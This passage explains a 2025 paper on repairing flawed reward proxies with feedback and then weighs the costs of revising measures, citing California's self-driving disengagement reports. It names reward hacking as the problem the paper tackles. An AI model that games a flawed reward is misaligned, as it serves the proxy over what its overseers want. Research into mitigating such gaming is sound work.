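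*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed proxy and corrects it with feedback, which somebody still has to supply. It proves that, under its assumptions, the policy that scores highest on the corrected proxy does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy.

Revising a measure also makes results harder to compare over time. When California replaced its disengagement reports, it got more informative data on self-driving cars but ended a series that went back years. An organisation can reduce this problem by calculating both the old and new measures for a while. It should also set review dates in advance, because a team that can revise its measure at any time may do so whenever the results are bad.
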